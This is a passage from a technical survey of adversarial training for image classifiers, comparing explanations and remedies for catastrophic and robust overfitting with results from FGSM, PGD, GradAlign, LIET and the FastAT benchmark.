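3. Train on the first point that the network gets wrong, or on the full perturbation if it gets them all right.

Training with the method did not collapse, and accuracy on training images under seven-step PGD came close to 100%. Because the method uses smaller perturbations early in training, Kim and colleagues ran a control in which every image got the average perturbation size that the method had used in that epoch. That run still collapsed, so choosing the size separately for each image matters, and reducing the average size is not enough.

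With three points per step, the method reached 32.3% accuracy on test images under AutoAttack, compared with 39.4% for seven-step PGD training, but it took 3.9 hours instead of 11.1. The timing of distortion is only correlated with catastrophic overfitting, and the distortion measure covers a single direction, whereas PGD can find errors in other directions.

### Easy features in the data

Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) asked in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* why training makes the loss so curved. They suspected that the network combines simple features, which an attacker can disturb, with more complex ones that resist attack. Once FGSM fails, the simple features are enough to lower the training loss, so the network can drop the complex ones.

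Nobody can list the robust and non-robust features of natural images, so Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added a feature of their own. Each CIFAR-10 image x with label y became

x + β · v(y)

where v(y) is a fixed pattern of +1s and −1s for each class, and β sets its strength. They then trained with FGSM at budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, at which the original images cause no collapse.

| Pattern strength | Result of FGSM training |
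|---|---|
| Much weaker than the budget | Same robustness as on the original images |
| Close to the budget | Catastrophic overfitting |
| Much stronger than the budget | High robustness, from the pattern alone |

A pattern of moderate strength is enough to classify clean images but not attacked ones, so a robust network has to combine it with the content of the image. To check this, the researchers trained networks with β = 8/255 and a budget of 6/255, then tested them on images with the correct patterns, no patterns, or the patterns of other classes. The PGD-trained network used both the patterns and the image content, while an ordinary network used only the patterns. The FGSM-trained network behaved like the PGD-trained one until about epoch 8, when it collapsed and began to behave like the ordinary one.

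They also tracked the curvature of the loss with respect to the image (sharpness concerns the weights). Curvature rose steeply at first under both PGD and FGSM training. It then levelled off with PGD, but with FGSM it grew to about 100 times the PGD level. Curvature followed the same course on the original CIFAR-10 images at 8/255.

A control experiment removed from each image everything that overlapped with the added patterns. The patterns and the images no longer interfered with each other, so the network could classify robustly from either one alone. Curvature stayed low and no run collapsed. This is good evidence that the need to combine features raises the curvature, at least for these artificial datasets.

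This explanation is less certain for natural images, because the added patterns are perfectly correlated with the labels and few natural features are. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also tried removing fine detail (high spatial frequencies) from CIFAR-10 to prevent the collapse that occurs without added patterns. At 8/255, this raised the robust accuracy of FGSM training from 0.0% to 47.0%, close to the 49.7% of PGD training on the same filtered images. At 16/255, accuracy remained 0.0%. The patterns that had induced the collapse were coarse, so fine detail cannot be the only kind of feature involved.

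In one version of the experiment, on a 100-class subset of ImageNet with added patterns, even PGD failed to find errors in the collapsed networks, but AutoAttack found them. Someone monitoring a run with PGD alone could therefore miss the collapse. The researchers suggest that the curvature that makes FGSM fail also made PGD fail.

### Perturbations as backdoor triggers

A backdoor attack on a classifier adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some training images so that the network learns to associate the trigger with a class. A related technique makes data "unlearnable" by adding such patterns to every training image while keeping the correct labels. The network then learns the patterns and does badly on clean images.

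Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, argue that FGSM perturbations can act as weak triggers. On this view, the perturbation contains a pattern typical of the class, as in label leaking, and the network develops a separate pathway that recognises it. The idea extends earlier work on "self-fitting", described in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, in which a network learns the information about itself that single-step perturbations contain. Some convolutional channels specialise in this information.

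To test for triggers, Zhao and colleagues kept a running average of the perturbations for each class and added a term to the loss that pushed new perturbations away from it. They tried all eight combinations of two FGSM variants, two networks and two datasets (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), with a budget of 16/255. All eight collapsed without the term, and none did with it. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the term raised final accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.0% to 14.8% with one variant and from 0.1% to 22.2% with the other.

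Some of Zhao and colleagues' other measurements fit the explanation less well. The perturbations for different classes were distinct in a stable network but overlapped completely in a collapsed one. A trigger that identifies the class should keep them distinct. Zhao and colleagues reply that the trigger is a small part of the perturbation. They also found that perturbations within a class were less alike in FGSM training than in PGD training, although only FGSM training collapses. The extra loss term might therefore work for another reason, for example by changing the gradients used to compute the attack.

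### Where the explanations agree and conflict

The first three accounts fit into one sequence. The network becomes more curved as it combines features, the gradient at the clean image stops predicting the loss elsewhere, and errors appear at points along the FGSM step that the full-size perturbation skips over. The linearity and distortion accounts describe the later stages, and the feature account offers a reason for the first.

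According to Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, the perturbations become noisy and meaningless after the collapse, and the network succeeds because they no longer do harm. Zhao and colleagues, who give the backdoor account, argue instead that the perturbations help the network by indicating the class.

Kim's results seem to support the second view. On CIFAR-10, their collapsed networks correctly classified 84.5% of clean test images and 95.1% of FGSM-perturbed ones. On Tiny ImageNet, the figures were 26.2% and 49.0%. When they attacked only the CIFAR-10 images that the networks already classified correctly, accuracy barely changed, at 84.4%. FGSM therefore did almost no harm to those images and led the networks to classify many of the others correctly.

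But random noise can have a similar effect. With a random start, every training image is noisy. One of Zhao's collapsed CIFAR-100 networks trained this way scored 39.4% on clean test images, 52.4% on images with only the starting noise and 47.4% under FGSM. All four of their collapsed networks trained with a random start were more accurate with the starting noise than under FGSM, by 0.2 to 6.5 points. Higher accuracy under FGSM than on clean images therefore doesn't prove that the perturbation reveals the label. The comparison should be with random noise of the same size.

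The accounts also imply different changes in the weights. Zhao and colleagues found that collapsed networks contain a few weights far larger than the average in their layer, which resembles the growing filter in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tiny network. But Pan could restore only a little robustness by resetting the weight arrays that had changed most, so large outliers may be a sign of the collapse but not the whole mechanism.

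### Random starts and larger noise

FGSM-RS, the random-start version of FGSM, usually takes a step of 1.25 times the budget and clips the result. Wong, Rice and Kolter suggested that FGSM-RS works because its perturbations are more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every PGD perturbation to a corner of the budget, where each pixel channel changes by the full amount. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so variety does not seem to matter.

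They proposed instead that the random start makes perturbations shorter, which improves the linear approximation. If ε is the budget and α the step size, the root-mean-square change per pixel channel is

√(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

For ε = 8/255 and α = 10/255, this is about 7/255, compared with 8/255 for plain FGSM. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 should then do about as well as FGSM-RS. With early stopping, it reached 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% for FGSM-RS and 36.4% for FGSM with the full step.

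N-FGSM is hard to reconcile with this explanation. It samples noise from a range wider than the budget and, according to *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025), does not clip the result. With noise of up to twice the budget and a full-size step in an independent direction, the typical change per channel would be about 12/255. N-FGSM's perturbations are therefore longer than FGSM's, yet N-FGSM prevents the collapse at budgets where FGSM-RS fails.

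*Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) reports that training on noisy images itself makes the loss more linear, whereas three other common augmentations (CutMix, Cutout and Mixup) do not. Noise may therefore act as an indirect linearity penalty, in which case the length of the perturbation would matter less.

A random start does not always prevent catastrophic overfitting. On CIFAR-10, it raised the largest budget at which 30-epoch training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but accuracy at 10/255 was 0%. On ImageNet at 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw the run with a random start collapse after three epochs while plain FGSM did not, though they tried only one seed.

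### Penalties for curvature

GradAlign, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, adds the shortfall in gradient alignment to the training loss:

L(x + δ) + λ · [1 − cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η))]

Here δ is the FGSM perturbation, η is random noise and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A common choice is λ = 0.2, which *SORA* uses for every network and dataset. The penalty depends only on the directions of the two gradients, so the network cannot reduce it by shrinking its gradients.

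With GradAlign, FGSM training did not collapse even at budgets of 24/255 and 32/255, or when a run lasted 200 epochs. Robust accuracy still declined slightly in runs longer than 30 epochs, which suggests that robust overfitting is a separate problem. GradAlign's main drawback is that it made training about three times as slow as plain FGSM, because its penalty contains a gradient that the weight update has to differentiate through.

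ELLE uses losses instead of gradients, which avoids the second differentiation that GradAlign needs. If the loss is linear, its value at a point between two others is the weighted average of the losses at those two points. ELLE penalises the squared difference from that average, which requires extra forward passes. Both methods encourage the loss to be locally linear, but they measure linearity differently and can fail in different runs.

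Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested GradAlign and N-FGSM on their images with added patterns. Both prevented catastrophic overfitting and reduced curvature, but some pattern strengths required a stronger penalty or more noise. A setting that works on one dataset may therefore be too weak for another.

### Smoother losses and steadier outputs

Other remedies are designed to prevent sudden changes in the loss during training. *Rethinking Fast Adversarial Training* (Zareapoor and Shamsolmoali, 2025) reports that catastrophic overfitting comes with abrupt, irregular fluctuations in the loss, especially at large budgets. Convergence smoothing, the "CS" in FGSM-RS-CS and FGSM-MEP-CS, penalises such changes for the training images whose loss departs most from its previous course. Zhao and colleagues note that the result depends heavily on how the method selects those images.

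Smoothing the training loss probably helps because the sudden drop in FGSM loss is part of the collapse, so penalising the drop also penalises the collapse. The risk is that a gradually weakening attack also produces a smooth training loss.

Other methods penalise the difference between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. You and Lee derived a bound that shows why this can help. If z and z′ are the class scores on the clean and attacked images, p the predicted probabilities on the clean image and y the correct answer as a vector of zeros and a one, then

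L(z′) ≤ L(z) + (z′ − z)·(p − y) + ¼‖z′ − z‖²

A small change in the scores limits the rise in the loss, but only for the perturbation used in training. If FGSM no longer finds harmful perturbations, the scores change little and the penalty has little effect. GradAlign compares gradients at random points, so it does not depend on the attack finding harmful perturbations.

FGSM-PGI also improves the attack's starting point. It stores each image's perturbation and starts the next epoch's attack from it, so single steps taken over several epochs partly approximate a multi-step PGD attack. Storing the perturbations takes memory. On Tiny ImageNet, FGSM-PGI needed 18.6 GB, compared with 4.6 GB for plain FGSM.

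### Removing label information

If the network exploits label information in the perturbations, training can try to remove it. Pan, Yao and two colleagues developed LIET for this purpose. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination*, they report that after a collapse, the label information in certain images can transfer to other images. LIET uses this as follows:

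1. Compute an FGSM perturbation for each class on a uniform grey image, which has no content of its own. The result approximates that class's label pattern.
2. For each training image, add or subtract the pattern of its own class, with equal probability.
3. Run FGSM from that starting point.
4. Train on the result, with a penalty on the difference between the predictions for the clean and attacked images.

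After step 2, the class pattern is equally likely to appear with either sign, so it becomes a less reliable clue. LIET stores only one pattern per class, which takes far less memory than storing a perturbation for every image. But LIET combines a new starting point with an output penalty, so its success alone does not show that removing label information prevents the collapse.

### The FastAT Benchmark

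The papers that introduced these methods used different networks, schedules and numbers of epochs, so their published scores are hard to compare. For the FastAT Benchmark, Pan and Yao reimplemented more than twenty of the methods in one codebase. Every CIFAR run uses a ResNet-18, 100 epochs, batches of 128, a one-cycle learning-rate schedule and no extra data. They ran each method with three seeds and used the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under PGD-10 for the final tests. They do not state the perturbation budget, but the accuracies are typical of 8/255.

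The table gives the mean accuracy under AutoAttack for selected methods, with the standard deviation over the three seeds. Training times are for CIFAR-10.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Seconds | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30 | 1,996 | 16.62 ± 0.54 | 14.87 ± 3.77 |
| FGSM-RS | 43.09 ± 5.33 | 1,902 | 21.42 ± 2.24 | 16.33 ± 0.67 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41 | 1,941 | 24.86 ± 0.46 | 18.79 ± 0.08 |
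| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62 | 5,612 | 25.37 ± 0.14 | 17.87 ± 0.21 |
| ELLE | 32.46 ± 25.27 | 2,943 | 21.21 ± 2.37 | 18.81 ± 0.21 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.64 ± 0.38 | 1,824 | 26.20 ± 0.26 | 18.74 ± 0.11 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89 ± 0.08 | 2,647 | 26.29 ± 0.16 | 19.55 ± 0.11 |
| NuAT (output penalty) | 50.10 ± 0.18 | 2,937 | 14.41 ± 3.29 | 10.20 ± 0.44 |
| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15 | 2,605 | 26.64 ± 0.13 | 19.88 ± 0.09 |
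| PGD, weight averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 7,027 | 26.90 ± 0.17 | 19.77 ± 0.16 |

On CIFAR-10, LIET came within half a point of PGD training while taking 37% of the training time. The gap is about four standard errors across seeds, so PGD's advantage is small but probably real. On Tiny ImageNet, LIET was 0.11 points ahead, which is about one standard error and could easily be chance. LIET's clean accuracy was lower than PGD's on all three datasets, by as much as seven points on CIFAR-100.

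N-FGSM and GradAlign were almost equally robust on CIFAR-10, but GradAlign took nearly three times as long. On Tiny ImageNet, GradAlign took 35,944 seconds, longer even than PGD at 28,573. N-FGSM, which adds extra noise, is therefore the better choice for most purposes. NuAT had the best single-step result on CIFAR-10 but the worst in the table on the other two datasets, so a good result on CIFAR-10 alone does not reliably predict performance on other datasets.

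ELLE's low mean on CIFAR-10 reflects the hidden failure that PGD-10 missed. On Tiny ImageNet, its spread was only 0.21.

The benchmark keeps the best checkpoint, so a run that collapses halfway through can still get a respectable score from its earlier weights. A small spread in scores therefore does not prove that training was stable. Plain FGSM regularly collapses on CIFAR-10, yet its standard deviation there is only 0.30. Final-epoch accuracy would better measure whether a remedy prevents the collapse.

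The choice of PGD baseline also affects the comparison. Pan and Yao state that weight averaging applies to every method, but they list PGD training at 50.49% on CIFAR-10 with it and 44.33% without it. Even N-FGSM would seem better than PGD against the lower figure, but most of that apparent advantage would come from weight averaging. Pan and Yao also helped develop LIET and reimplemented its competitors themselves, so an independent repeat would make the ranking more convincing.

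Kim's method, which tests points along the FGSM step, reached 51.5% accuracy under PGD-50 on CIFAR-10 but only 38.3% under AutoAttack. That gap is 13 points, compared with about 4 for PGD training with weight averaging. Checking for errors along the FGSM direction seems to leave other errors that PGD also misses.

### Larger budgets and other kinds of perturbation

Remedies that work at a perturbation budget of 8/255 often fail at 16/255. Zhao and colleagues compared several at 16/255, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. These included FGSM-MEP, which starts each attack from a running average of the image's earlier perturbations, and a weight penalty, which they proposed themselves.

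| Method | AutoAttack, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, final network | Runs without collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 12.6% | 0.0% | 0 of 3 |
| GradAlign | 17.0% | 0.0% | 0 of 3 |
| NuAT | 18.4% | 18.1% | 3 of 3 |
| FGSM-RS, weight penalty | 15.7% | 15.7% | 3 of 3 |
| FGSM-MEP | 12.4% | 0.0% | 0 of 3 |
| FGSM-MEP, weight penalty | 22.5% | 22.2% | 3 of 3 |

GradAlign's failure contradicts Andriushchenko and Flammarion's results, in which it worked at even larger budgets. The two groups used different training schedules and may also have used different penalty strengths. Ortiz-Jimenez's experiments suggest that penalty strength can determine whether GradAlign works.

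The weight penalty targets the outliers that Zhao and colleagues found in collapsed networks. If w̄ is the average size of the weights in a layer, a weight w adds roughly

exp(|w − w̄|/w̄ − 10) · |w − w̄|

to the loss. The exponential factor is 0.007 for a weight that differs from the average by 5w̄, 1 at 10w̄ and 7.4 at 12w̄, so the penalty barely affects ordinary weights. Penalising the squares of all weights did not prevent the collapse, and clipping the outliers made training unstable.

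Zhao and colleagues also tried to repair networks after a collapse by fine-tuning them on clean images for one epoch, as defenders do against backdoors. When they fine-tuned all layers, all three runs of each FGSM variant ended with some robustness. When they fine-tuned only some of the layers, most runs collapsed again. They warn that the benefit tends to be short-lived.

The cause can also depend on what the attacker may change. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against l₀ Bounded Perturbations* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) studies attacks that may alter only a limited number of input features. In this setting, catastrophic overfitting occurs because a single-step attack picks poor locations to change, and existing remedies for other kinds of perturbation do not properly prevent it.

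## Robust overfitting: why robustness declines while the training loss falls

An adversarially trained network can also lose robustness when the training attack is working properly. The robust training loss keeps falling, and accuracy under strong attacks keeps rising on the training images, but robust accuracy on new images peaks and then declines. Rice and colleagues named this pattern robust overfitting. It surprised researchers because the test error of ordinary image classifiers usually keeps falling even after they fit every training image.

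### From the best epoch to the last

Rice and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10 and a budget of 8/255. Robust test error fell to 43.2% just after the first learning-rate cut, at epoch 100, and then rose to 51.4% by epoch 200. They found similar declines in robustness on other datasets, including SVHN. The final figures in the table are averages over the last five epochs.

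| Dataset and budget | Robust error, best epoch | Robust error, final | Clean error, same best epoch | Clean error, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

On the three smaller datasets, clean error fell slightly while robust error rose, so the clean curve does not show the loss of robustness. Robustness declined less on SVHN and CIFAR-10 when the budget limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation. On CIFAR-10, for example, robust error rose from 28.4% to 31.1%.

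The ImageNet decline is the largest but the hardest to interpret. Rice and colleagues started from a released model with a robust error of 66.4% and trained it further at a low learning rate. Its robust error varied widely, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points over the last five epochs. Clean error also rose by 13.5 points, so part of the decline may be a general deterioration of the network.

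Rice and colleagues describe a rise in robust test loss, but their curves plot robust test error. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, plotted both for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and both got worse after the first learning-rate cut. Loss and error need not start rising at the same epoch or rise equally fast, because the loss also rises when the model becomes more confident in its existing mistakes, which adds no errors. The checkpoint with the lowest loss may therefore differ from the one with the lowest error.

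### How it differs from catastrophic overfitting

Both failures reduce robust test accuracy, but the training images tell them apart.

| | Robust overfitting | Catastrophic overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| PGD accuracy on training images | Keeps rising | Falls to near zero |
| PGD accuracy on test images | Declines over many epochs | Usually collapses within about an epoch |
| Attack needed to detect it | The training attack, on held-out images | A stronger attack, on any images |
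| Training methods affected | Single-step and multi-step | Mainly single-step |

Adversarial training with FGSM can suffer from either catastrophic or robust overfitting. When Rice and colleagues trained with random-start FGSM for 200 epochs, a step size of 10/255 led to catastrophic overfitting. A step size of 7/255 avoided it, but robust test error still rose from a best of 53.7% to 59.8% at the end of training. Strengthening the training attack therefore does not remove the need for held-out images.

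### The learning-rate schedule

The decline on CIFAR-10 began so soon after the learning-rate cut that Rice and colleagues tested whether a gentler schedule would prevent it. They compared the usual piecewise schedule with four others, using a ResNet-18:

- nine small cuts spread over 500 epochs
- a linear fall from 0.1 to 0.01 between epochs 100 and 150
- a cosine schedule
- a cyclic schedule

The smoother schedules gave smoother curves, but robust overfitting still occurred, and none matched the best error of the piecewise schedule. The cyclic schedule reached its best point near the end of training, when its learning rate was low. Lengthening it from 200 to 300 epochs raised both the best and the final error.

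A short cyclic schedule can end training before robustness starts to decline. With 50 epochs of FGSM training, the final robust error was 53.2%, close to that of the best epoch in the 200-epoch run. However, shorter runs learned too little and longer ones overfitted.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, cut the learning rate at different epochs. Robustness declined after the cut each time, but not in a run that kept the original rate. On SVHN, however, where Rice and colleagues started with a rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, robust error began to rise before any cut. These results suggest that a low learning rate allows the decline, whether training starts with one or reaches it through a cut.

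A low learning rate also produces the epoch with the lowest robust error. Cutting the rate to 0.006 gave a best robust error of 46.0%, compared with 46.7% for a cut to 0.01 and 49.3% for a cut to 0.05. Avoiding the cut would therefore prevent the later decline in robustness, but would also give up most of the improvement that comes before it.

Using a smaller network does not prevent robust overfitting either. Rice and colleagues found a large gap between the best and final error at every network width they tried. Doubling the usual width improved the best error from 43.2% to 41.8% and the final error from 51.4% to 48.8%. At every width, the best checkpoint fitted its training images less closely than the final one.

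### Early stopping and the apparent gains of newer methods

Robust overfitting can distort comparisons between training methods if one run stops near its best epoch and another continues past its own. The published robust error for TRADES on CIFAR-10 was 43.4%, which researchers regarded as a substantial improvement on PGD training. When Rice and colleagues ran the TRADES code for longer, robust error was 44.1% at the best epoch and 50.6% at the end. The released code cut the learning rate at epoch 75 and stopped after epoch 76, which was close to the best point.

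Plain PGD training reached 42.3% error at its best epoch, with the same architecture and 20-step attack. Under a slightly stronger attack, the errors were 43.2% for PGD training and 45.0% for TRADES. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match virtually all the recent gains from newer algorithms. They chose the best epochs by test error, so both methods' figures are slightly optimistic.

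### Rising curvature and gradient noise

Xu and Zhang explain the decline through random fluctuations in the weights. Each small batch gives a slightly different gradient, so the weights keep moving around even when the average loss has stopped falling. These movements do more harm in directions where the loss curves steeply. The explanation has four steps:

1. A high learning rate keeps the weights out of sharply curved regions, because updates there would be unstable.
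2. A cut in the learning rate shrinks the fluctuations at once, and robust test error drops.
3. The lower rate also lets training enter more sharply curved regions, where it can reduce the robust training loss further.
4. Curvature and gradient noise grow there, the harm from the fluctuations increases again, and robust test error rises.

With learning rate η and momentum κ (the share of the previous update carried into the next), updates are stable only where the curvature λ is below 2(1 + κ)/η. For κ = 0.9, this limit is 38 at η = 0.1, 380 at η = 0.01 and 3,800 at η = 0.001.

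Xu and Zhang derived an upper bound on the expected robust loss for new data. One of its terms is half the sum, over all directions, of the curvature times the variance σ² of the weights. Once the fluctuations have settled, each direction contributes

λσ² = ηγ / [(1 − κ)(2 − ηλ/(1 + κ))]

where γ is the variance of the gradient noise. In their CIFAR-10 run, the largest curvature values rose about fourfold between epochs 100 and 150, and gradient noise about doubled. The table applies these changes to a direction that starts with λ = 20 and γ = 1, which are illustrative values.

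| Stage | η | λ | γ | λσ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first cut | 0.1 | 20 | 1 | 1.06 |
| Just after it | 0.01 | 20 | 1 | 0.053 |
| Before the second cut | 0.01 | 80 | 2 | 0.127 |
| Just after it | 0.001 | 80 | 2 | 0.010 |

The term falls sharply and then more than doubles, as it must if the explanation is right. Most of the increase comes from the noise, because quadrupling the curvature alone would raise the term by only 20%. The second cut reduces the term to less than a fifth of its level just after the first cut, yet Xu and Zhang found that robust test accuracy fell further in the last stage. Other parts of the bound, or something outside it, must account for this further drop in accuracy.

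Comparisons with other training methods give the explanation some support. In ordinary training, curvature and noise also grew after the first cut but fell almost to zero after the second, and there was no comparable decline. However, Xu and Zhang estimated the variance from a formula, and only for the 20 most curved directions. All the runs also used the same small batch size, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of gradient noise, and sharpness can behave differently in full-batch adversarial training.

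### The trainer and the attack out of balance

Wang, Li and colleagues explain the same learning-rate effect by what the network memorises. They treat adversarial training as a game between the trainer (the procedure that updates the weights) and the attack. At a high learning rate, the two are balanced and robust accuracy stays roughly constant. At a lower rate, the trainer can fit finer decision boundaries around individual images, and the attack becomes too weak to balance it.

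The harm comes from non-robust features, patterns that help to classify clean images but that an attacker can change within the budget. Suppose the two classes are cats and dogs:

1. Before the cut, the attack adds dog-like non-robust features to a training image of a cat, and the network classifies it as a dog.
2. After the cut, the network manages to fit this image and learns to associate those dog-like features with cats.
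3. An attacker can now make a test image of a dog look like a cat to the network by adding dog-like features, which are easier to find from a dog image than features of another class.

To test the memorisation step, Wang, Li and colleagues saved training examples that fooled the network at epoch 60 and tested later versions on them. Without a learning-rate cut, the network still got fewer than 25% of them right after epoch 150. With a cut, it got most of them right, but robust test accuracy did not improve.

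They also tested a more specific prediction. If the attack often turned cats into dogs on the training images before the cut, errors that turn dogs into cats should increase on the test images afterwards. The correlation between the two rose steadily after the cut and stayed close to zero without one. The explanation also predicts that attacks on test images should need fewer features of the target class, and the researchers observed this too.

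The decline in robustness grew with the size of the learning-rate cut, from no cut to a factor of 20. It also grew with the attack budget used in training up to about 10/255, but shrank at larger budgets, where the network could no longer fit the attacked images as well. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) likewise reports a milder decline at 2/255 than at larger budgets up to 8/255.

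The paired errors are the most distinctive evidence, but they do not prove that non-robust features are responsible. A training photograph of a cat that looks like a dog could have the same effect. If the network memorises it as a cat, an attack may more easily make the network classify similar test images of dogs as cats.

### Hard examples and unsuitable labels

Some training images may contribute more to robust overfitting than others. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network misclassified them during training. After the learning-rate cut, robust accuracy on the 10,000 hardest images began to rise, and robust test accuracy began to fall. Accuracy on the 10,000 easiest images barely changed.

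Removing the hardest images from training improved robustness, although it lowered clean accuracy.

| Images removed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 51.8% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.3% | 49.7% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.7% | 53.4% |

This comparison is good evidence that the choice of images matters, since removing the same number of easy images had the opposite effect. However, the 1.6-point gain is small compared with the 8-point decline in Rice's CIFAR-10 run. The two experiments may not be directly comparable, but hard examples probably explain only part of the decline.

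Lee and colleagues argue that networks can fit these images only by memorising them. A network trained with the 5,000 hardest images reached up to 100% robust accuracy on them, while one trained without them scored 0%. The ranking selects images that networks tend to get wrong, which makes the 0% less surprising.

Ordinary training on only the 10,000 hardest images reached 77.6% clean test accuracy, almost the same as training on the 10,000 easiest. PGD training on the hardest images reached only 19.9% clean accuracy and 8.7% robust accuracy, which is below chance. PGD training on the easiest images reached 61.6% and 39.6%. The hard images therefore contain enough information for ordinary classification, but too little of it survives an attack.

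In another experiment, giving the 5,000 hardest images random labels hardly changed the robust test curve, but doing the same to the 5,000 easiest steadily reduced robust accuracy. The correct labels of the hardest images seem to add almost nothing to robustness.

Lee and colleagues also prove that adding hard examples lowers a linear classifier's robust accuracy on normal ones, but the proof is less convincing than these experiments. The classifier is right when c·z + b·y is positive, where y is the label, z measures the evidence left after the attack, c is the weight on that evidence and b is a constant bias. Hard examples reduce c. If b is zero, changing the size of c cannot change the sign, so hard examples do no harm. The result therefore depends on b being nonzero, although the two classes are equally common.

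A related explanation is that robust overfitting comes from the labels rather than the images. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out that some images lie close to a decision boundary, so a small perturbation makes them ambiguous. With standard labels, the target probability for the correct class is still 1, which the network may reach only by memorising the example.

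Dong and colleagues showed that networks can memorise adversarial examples. When they replaced all the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, TRADES still reached almost 100% robust training accuracy. PGD training failed to converge at first, but succeeded when they started with the clean loss and gradually replaced it with the adversarial loss. These experiments do not show that networks memorise to the same extent when the labels are correct.

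### Sharp minima

At a sharp minimum, a small shift in the weights raises the loss a lot. The loss on new images differs slightly from the loss on the training images, so its minimum may lie at slightly different weights. This mismatch raises the loss on new images only a little if the minimum is broad, but much more if it is sharp. According to Wang, Li and colleagues, earlier work found that the loss becomes much sharper during robust overfitting, though it was unclear why.

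Methods that flatten the loss landscape usually reduce the decline in robustness, but this is weak evidence that flatness is responsible. Xu and Zhang observed that one such method, adversarial weight perturbation, also leaves the robust training loss high. It may help only because the network fits its training images less closely.

Dong and colleagues found more direct evidence against flatness as a complete explanation. They compared networks trained with true and random labels using four measures of complexity, including the flatness of the loss with respect to the weights and its curvature with respect to the image. None of the four adequately explained the size of the gap between robust training and test accuracy.

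### What would separate the explanations

The explanations overlap because memorising a difficult image can require a complicated boundary, which may make the loss sharper. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists both sharp loss landscapes and memorisation as key factors. But each explanation implies a prediction that does not follow from the others.

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction | Evidence so far |
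|---|---|---|
| Curvature and gradient noise | Reducing gradient noise after the cut, for example with larger batches, slows the decline | Noise and test error rise together |
| Trainer and attack out of balance | New test errors reverse the direction of earlier training errors | Observed after the cut and not without it |
| Hard examples | Removing the hardest images helps, but removing easy ones does not | Observed, with a gain of 1.6 points |
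| Unsuitable labels | Less certain labels help even if the images stay the same | Observed with several methods |
| Sharp minima | Among networks with the same robust training loss, flatter ones have a smaller gap | Mixed |

Most remedies also make the network fit its training images less closely, so their success is compatible with several rows of the table. Comparing methods at the same robust training loss, rather than the same epoch, would remove much of this ambiguity. If a remedy did no better at equal training loss, it would probably be working as a slower form of early stopping.

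### Early stopping and ordinary regularisation

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means measuring robust accuracy on held-out images after each epoch and keeping the weights from the best epoch. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images held out, Rice and colleagues obtained a robust test error of 46.9%. Choosing the epoch on the test set itself gave 46.7%, so a small validation set was enough.

They then tried common methods for reducing overfitting, each with the best settings they could find: cutout, which hides a random square of each image; mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels; and penalties that discourage large weights.

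| Method | Robust error, best epoch | Robust error, final |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| Penalty on absolute weights | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| Penalty on squared weights | 46.4% | 51.4% or 55.2% |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| 500,000 extra images | 40.2% | 47.1% |

For early stopping, "final" means the checkpoint chosen with held-out images. The penalty on squared weights has two values because the paper's tables disagree. Strong penalties could remove the gap between training and test error, but only by making both errors high.

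An ordinary classifier labelled the extra images. Training with them gave by far the best single epoch, but robust test error then varied over a range of almost 10 points, even after training error had settled. The final average was no better than with early stopping alone. Rice and colleagues attribute the gap in this row mainly to these fluctuations rather than to a steady decline, so choosing a good checkpoint still mattered.

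### Weight averaging, weight perturbation and smoothing

Early stopping keeps a good network but gains nothing from further training. Other methods try to make the later epochs useful. Wang, Li and colleagues compared several of them on CIFAR-10, training a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Method | AutoAttack, best epoch | AutoAttack, final | Clean accuracy, final |
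|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 47.5% | 42.3% | 84.7% |
| Weight averaging | 49.9% | 43.8% | 84.9% |
| Distillation and weight averaging | 49.8% | 49.4% | 84.5% |
| Averaged predictions as targets | 50.1% | 49.1% | 82.6% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 50.1% | 49.9% | 80.6% |
| ReBAT | 51.1% | 51.2% | 81.9% |

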